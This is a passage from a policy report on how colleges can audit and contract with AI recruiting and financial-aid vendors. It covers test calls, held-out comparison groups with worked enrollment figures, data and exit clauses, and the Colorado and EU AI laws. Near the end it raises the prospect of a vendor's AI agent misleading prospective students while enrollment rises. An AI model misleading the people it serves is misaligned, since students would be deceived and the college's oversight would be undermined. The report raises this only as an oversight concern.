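Auditors can also make test calls. They might pose as an applicant and ask 200 times whether a nursing degree qualifies graduates for a license in another state. They could then change only the applicant's income or accent and check whether the agent gives different advice. The calls should come from ordinary phone numbers so that the vendor cannot treat them differently.

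The main difficulty is that an AI system can change its behavior overnight, which an entire call center of human recruiters rarely does. The vendor may switch to a new model, or the company that supplies its model may update it, and earlier tests may no longer apply. Contracts should therefore require notice of each new version, and the college should repeat the same test calls after every change.

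### Student data and ending the contract

The college should ask whether the vendor uses student data to improve its models, whether it keeps those improvements for that college alone, and how it anonymizes the data. EDUCAUSE Review suggests similar questions. Broken promises about data are hard to detect, but the college can borrow an old method from the mailing-list business and add invented prospects with unique email addresses to its list. If another university writes to one of them, someone has shared the list. This method cannot detect whether the vendor has trained a model on the data, and removing information from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file.

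AI vendors should be easier to leave than OPMs because they usually do not teach students. But a college can still lose its call history, its tested scripts and the phone number that students know when it leaves. The most common clause in Sun and Turner's review let each side keep the material it created, which would let an AI vendor keep the scripts it wrote. Sun and Turner prefer a clause that gives the university ownership of everything created under the contract. EDUCAUSE Review says colleges may want to avoid AI contracts of three years or more, because the technology and their own needs are changing quickly.

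### Did the vendor cause the gain?

A vendor that raises enrollment may claim credit for students who would have enrolled anyway. A college or an auditor can measure the vendor's effect by using a randomly chosen comparison group that the vendor never contacts, but not by comparing this year with last year.

Suppose a university gives an AI recruiting vendor a list of 10,000 prospective students and pays $1,000 for each additional student. The prospects live abroad and cannot receive federal aid, so the incentive compensation ban does not apply. The university removes 2,000 names at random before the calls begin.

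Of the 8,000 people the vendor contacts, 432 (5.4 percent) enroll. In the held-out group, 100 (5.0 percent) enroll. The enrollment rate the year before was 4.5 percent.

| Method | Expected enrollment without the vendor | Students credited to the vendor | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's rate, 4.5 percent | 360 | 72 | $72,000 |
| Held-out group's rate, 5.0 percent | 400 | 32 | $32,000 |

The methods' estimates differ by 40 students because enrollment also rose among people the vendor never contacted. The university may have offered a new scholarship or had a better list. If the university pays $72,000 and the vendor added only 32 students, it pays $2,250 per added student instead of $1,000. A contract that paid $1,000 for everyone who enrolled would cost $432,000, or $13,500 per added student.

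The held-out comparison is fairer but imprecise at this size. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of a percentage point between the groups. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 54 students to a gain of about 118, so it includes both zero and 72. To detect a gain of 0.4 percentage points reliably, the university would need about 48,000 people in each group, which would take nearly a decade at 10,000 prospects a year.

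The university could pool results over several years or with other clients of the same vendor. It could also measure a more common outcome than enrollment, such as completed applications, although applicants do not always enroll. If it cannot do either, it should not tie a fee to the result. More data would not fix the year-on-year method, which would still credit the vendor with changes that had other causes.

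The comparison also matters when the fee is flat, because it could decide whether a college renews the contract. The College of Charleston's AI recruiter was to cost about $150,000 a year. At that price, each added student would cost about $2,100 if the vendor added 72 and about $4,700 if it added 32.

For a fair test, the university should draw the held-out group itself and choose the measure of success in advance. It should count everyone on the vendor's list, including people who never answered, because those who did may already have been more interested.

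The plan for APUS's AI-calling pilots does not mention a randomly chosen group of leads who would get no calls. Comparing the AI agents with the human call center can help the university choose between them, but it cannot show how many of the old leads would have come back without a call.

A college cannot hide ChatGPT's answers from a random group of students, but it could test AI-search optimization by first optimizing the web pages of a randomly chosen half of its degree programs and comparing them with the rest. A random test of scholarships would give similar students different amounts, which many families would consider unfair. But colleges that use the models already offer similar students different amounts, and a random test would at least show the effects of those differences.

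### The AI laws in Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect and drops that law's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Decisions about education count, including price differences that are reasonably likely to materially limit a person's access, but advertising, marketing and search do not.

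The EU AI Act classifies software meant to determine access or admission to education as high-risk. Vendors of high-risk systems must document them, build in automatic logging and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that some systems already on the market have a grace period.

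The Act's transparency rules include a requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the rules took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and December 2 for older ones.

| Vendor's work | Colorado's law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI-search optimization | Not covered | Not high-risk |
| AI recruiting agent | Usually not covered, unless it helps decide who gets in | Must disclose that it is AI; high-risk if it helps decide admission |
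| Aid optimization | Covered if the price difference materially limits access | Unclear, since the list refers to access and admission, not price |
| Admissions scoring | Covered | High-risk |

The EU column matters mainly to European universities and the vendors that sell to them. It is less clear how far the Act reaches an American college that considers an applicant from Germany.

Another Colorado law that takes effect on January 1 requires operators of conversational AI services to disclose that users are talking to AI, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law could cover a college's public chatbot.

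The effect on aid optimization could be large. Suppose a college's software offers one student $15,000 and a similar student $20,000. The college could argue that the $5,000 difference does not materially limit access. But if its own model predicts that the smaller offer cuts the student's chance of enrolling from 70 to 60 percent, the prediction is evidence against that argument.

If the smaller offer counts as an adverse outcome, the college must explain the software's role within 30 days. The August draft of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of a student who applies for a full scholarship and receives half of tuition. In that case, the school must send the student a notice with the main reasons. If a reason is an inference about the student, the notice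 must identify the inference and the data behind it. An honest college might therefore tell a student that it expected them to enroll without more money because they had toured the campus and opened every email.

The law also helps the college supervise its vendor. The vendor must describe the software's known limits and give notice of important updates, including changes to default settings. It must keep version records for three years. It may withhold trade secrets, but must tell the college when it does. The August draft adds that a vendor building on another company's model must try to obtain that company's documentation and pass it on. A college that cannot explain how the software influenced a decision would violate the law.

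Businesses object to the cost of compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state has published no estimate of it. He also considers it infeasible to name every source of a vendor's data, which the October revision still required. That is a fair complaint from a company that buys data from brokers, but a college's aid model relies mostly on information from applicants and the college itself, so its list should be much shorter.

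Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organization 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has sued, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. According to the legal news site LawFuel, xAI will ask the court to block the law once the state has finished its rules, and the suspension will last until 14 days after the court decides on that request. Colleges may therefore have duties on January 1 that nobody can yet enforce.

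### The cost for small colleges

Colorado's law has no size threshold and covers nonprofits, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California's rules start on the same day but apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only when software substantially replaces human decisions. Colorado lets colleges use the notice and appeal procedures they already have under the federal student privacy law, which should save them some work.

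Small colleges may struggle more with bargaining than with paperwork. The officials interviewed for EDUCAUSE Review thought vendors favored large universities, which sign bigger contracts, and elite ones, which improve a vendor's reputation. A small college may find it hard to get a vendor's attention, and even harder to get the vendor to share its prompts.

EDUCAUSE's Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Tool (HECVAT) can help. It is a shared spreadsheet of security and privacy questions that vendors complete for colleges, and its fourth version adds questions about AI. A college would still have to ask its own questions about payment formulas and optimization targets.

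Colleges that use the same vendor could also share an auditor. The American Council on Education estimates that a yearly audit costs $40,000 to $50,000, so 20 colleges splitting it would pay $2,000 to $2,500 each. The auditor would still need to sample each college's calls, because the same software can have different instructions for each client.

### Can contracts do the job alone?

There is a good case for leaving supervision to contracts, because a college can change its terms each year, while a regulation may take longer to write than a model stays in use. Contracts can also cover optimization targets, and they avoid the problem with the Education Department's withdrawn 2023 guidance on contractors, which was too broad.

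The OPM record weakens this case, since many heads of online learning were not confident they could draft a strong contract. In Sun and Turner's review, clauses letting universities audit an OPM were much more common than clauses requiring the OPM to send regular financial reports. A college without the time or staff to conduct audits would gain little from the right to do so.

Contracts work best when the college and the vendor want different things. A college that suspects a vendor of billing for students it did not recruit has good reason to demand the logs. If the vendor's agent misleads students and enrollment rises, the college may prefer not to investigate. In the Study Across the Pond case, the government alleged that a university official helped keep a contract from regulators. A contract clause cannot solve that problem, because either side can choose not to enforce it. An outside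 auditor therefore needs the vendor list and the payment terms even if nobody at the college has complained.
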